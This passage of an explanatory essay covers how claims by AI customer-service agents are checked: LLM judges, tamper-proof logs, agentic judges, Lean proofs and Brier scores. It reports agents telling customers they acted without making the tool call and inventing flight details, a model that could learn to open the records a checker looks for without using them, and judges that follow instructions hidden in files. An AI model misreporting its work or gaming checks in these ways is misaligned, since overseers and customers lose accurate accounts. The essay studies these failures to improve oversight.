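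The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to identify which tasks called for a change. It checked only whether a change was called for and whether the agent made one. People judged the agent's decision to act or hold back to be wrong in 53 conversations, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

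A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Giving it the policy document made it stricter but no better at telling correct conversations from incorrect ones. It then caught all 11 changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct in every respect.

Summaries of logs can omit details needed to check a request. The study's gates rejected valid requests because their digest left out such details. The digest kept only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one conversation the order's status appeared at character 950. In another, the digest shrank from 20 messages to 8 and lost the customer's proof of identity. The study confirmed this cause only in these two conversations, so missing details may not explain why the gates failed to reduce forbidden changes overall.

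### Successes that break the rules

An agent can finish a task correctly and still misinform the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) audited three agents on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. They compared what each agent had seen, said and done to check whether its actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy and the customer's data correctly, and whether it had taken the actions it claimed.

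Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes involved at least one violation. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when tasks with violations no longer counted as successes, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would do something and then never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 more often miscalculated refunds or invented flight details.

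A GPT-5 judge made these assessments, including those of GPT-5's own work. It had the policy, the correct outcome and the transcript, and it answered a separate question about each kind of violation. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and agreed with it 94–95% of the time. This suggests that the judge was not too strict, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, though the review could not show how many violations it missed.

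### Who controls the log

A log is useful evidence only if the agent can't write to it. If the refund model fills in "order record opened" itself, the entry is only the model's claim. The software that runs the tools has to make the entry and store it where the agent can't edit or delete it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a wrapper around the agent did this, and it counted a database change only when the tool returned a result without an error.

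The agent's developer may have a similar conflict of interest. A company that sells a refund agent and holds the only copy of the agent's logs could leave out embarrassing entries. The shop should keep its own copy or have an independent party keep one. Even a log with nothing removed can be incomplete. For example, GroundEval cannot detect evidence that a developer put into the prompt beforehand, because no tool call fetched it.

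If a complete log contains no lookup of the order record, the model's claim to have checked it is false. A recorded lookup, however, doesn't prove that the model used the result. In another GroundEval case, the agent had to decide whether an outside contact would have taken place without an earlier incident. It opened the incident's ticket, which listed the message thread connecting the two, but did not follow the link. It wrongly concluded that the events were unrelated because they concerned different topics.

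Both refund models would open the order record, so their logs could be identical. In training, a model could also learn to open every record that a checker looks for and then decide as before, which would take a few extra tool calls. An evaluator would have to change the records' contents and run the model again to see whether they affected the decision, and that is a test of behaviour. Cao and colleagues accept that their audit can't detect flawed reasoning behind correct actions. They suggest logging the reasoning text too, but the evaluator would then again need to know whether that text is faithful.

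### Judges that collect their own evidence

In the wiki case, a judge could have opened the page. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of systems that make this kind of check. Unlike an ordinary LLM judge, an agentic judge runs its own checks, such as executing code, searching the web or inspecting files, and uses the results in its verdict.

So far, the extra work has not made agentic judges consistently better. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that only reason, all built on small models. On RM-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that can write and run code, scored 83.7%. The judges that only reason scored 70–74%, and the other four agentic judges scored 50–67%. On JudgeBench, the best judge that only reasons scored 67.7%, slightly above TIR-Judge's 66.7%. Both tests use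 finished responses, often with little to investigate outside them, so they may understate how well agentic judges can assess an agent's work.

Agentic judges can also fail in new ways, such as by investigating the wrong claim, misreading a search result or following instructions hidden in a file they open. You et al. warn that a verdict may then look well supported even though the checks failed. An evaluator would therefore need a log of the judge's actions as well as the agent's.

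### What a proof checker accepts

Some claims can be checked without investigating the world, because they follow from definitions and stated assumptions. Lean is a programming language for writing such claims and their proofs in an exact notation. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results already proved. Persuasive wording can't affect the result, because the kernel checks only the formal content. A user can leave a gap with a placeholder or add a new axiom, but an evaluator can find both by having Lean list everything the finished proof assumes.

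A proof checker is most valuable when a proof is too long for any one person to check, as with the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The theorem is that each finite simple group belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions.

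The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Translating a proof into formal steps can expose errors that expert readers missed. With a complete formal version, a reader could find out whether the steps were valid by running a proof checker, without having to read them all or trust whoever wrote them.

A proof checker would not show how an AI system found the steps of a proof. The system might work out each argument, translate a published proof line by line, or try variations until the checker accepts one, and the same finished proof would pass in every case. Text that merely looks like a proof would fail, so somebody has to do the mathematical work, but it need not be the system that submits the proof.

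A formal proof also doesn't show whether a model's reasoning text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. Lean would accept a proof that 36 + 59 = 95 whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had carried a digit, as it claimed, or used its table of approximate sums.

### Whether the statement is the right one

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the shop numbers the days of the year, so that a delivery on 3 March falls on day 62 and a request on 20 March falls on day 79. The deadline rule should require that the request day minus the delivery day, here 17, be at most 30. In Lean, subtraction of counting numbers never goes below zero, so 62 − 79 is 0. If a developer accidentally swapped the two days, a model could give a valid proof that *every* request made after delivery met the deadline, even one made 200 days late.

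A formal statement of the classification theorem carries the same risk on a larger scale. If one family were defined so broadly that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, but the checker would still accept it. Mathematicians therefore have to read the definitions of the families and the exceptions, which is far less work than checking 15,000 pages of proof.

Ordinary reasoning text has to be translated into a formal language before a program can check it as a proof. MATH-VF, a system described by You and colleagues, turns each step of a written maths solution into a formal statement and verifies it. If the translation is wrong, the system checks a different argument from the one the model wrote. The premises also need separate evidence. A proof can establish that 17 days is within the limit, but the date the parcel arrived has to come from the delivery record.

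### How far each check reaches

| Check | What a model needs to pass | What it can pass without | Claims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An explanation that fits its behaviour in new cases | Having used those reasons this time, or having good ones | Which factors change its decisions |
| Records | Logged actions that match its claims and the required procedure | Taking account of what it found | What it opened, changed or had permission to use |
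| Proof | Valid steps from the stated premises to the stated conclusion | True premises, the intended statement, or its own work | Mathematics, and rules exact enough to formalise |

In the shop example, prediction is the most useful of the three checks for catching the model that favours premium members, because that model's log and arithmetic could both be flawless. It is also the least certain check, because the manager has to think to vary membership, and a few surprising decisions could be random. Proof gives the most certain result, but only about the part of the decision that is easiest to check anyway.

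None of the checks can settle a value judgement. Prediction can test whether a model applies its stated values consistently, as it did with GPT-5.2 and the swerving car, but a model can also apply a bad principle consistently. Explanations were also least informative on moral dilemmas, where their average normalised gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes diagnoses. A log can show that a model read the arguments on both sides, and a proof can show that a choice follows from the principle "save the greater number", but neither gives a reason to accept that principle.

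Applying a written policy can involve judgement too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people with the same policy document agreed 65% of the time on whether an agent had complied with it, and 74% after a meeting to clarify the criterion. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched an estimated 68.8% of the final labels, and none of the four main automatic evaluators did better.

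Forecasts are hard for a different reason, because the facts that would settle them don't exist yet. Suppose the refund model says there is an 80% chance that the shop will resell the returned item at full price. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator can calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast that the item will sell therefore scores 0.04 if it sells and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, but one result is weak evidence of the forecast's quality, because an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

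The score becomes informative over many items. If the shop resells 80% of its returns at full price, a model that writes "80%" for every item will average 0.16. Suppose that 70% of returned items are unmarked and have a 95% chance of reselling, while the rest have a 45% chance. A model that recognises the difference and gives those probabilities will average about 0.11. It can't get that lower score by repeating a stock phrase, because it has to use information about the items.

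Even a good average is evidence only for the forecasts, not for the reasons given for them. A model might predict well from an item's brand while writing about its condition. The manager could change the stated condition to see whether the forecast changes, and check a log to confirm that the model opened the photographs it cites. Both checks can be done on the day of the forecast, but neither shows whether 80% was the right number.
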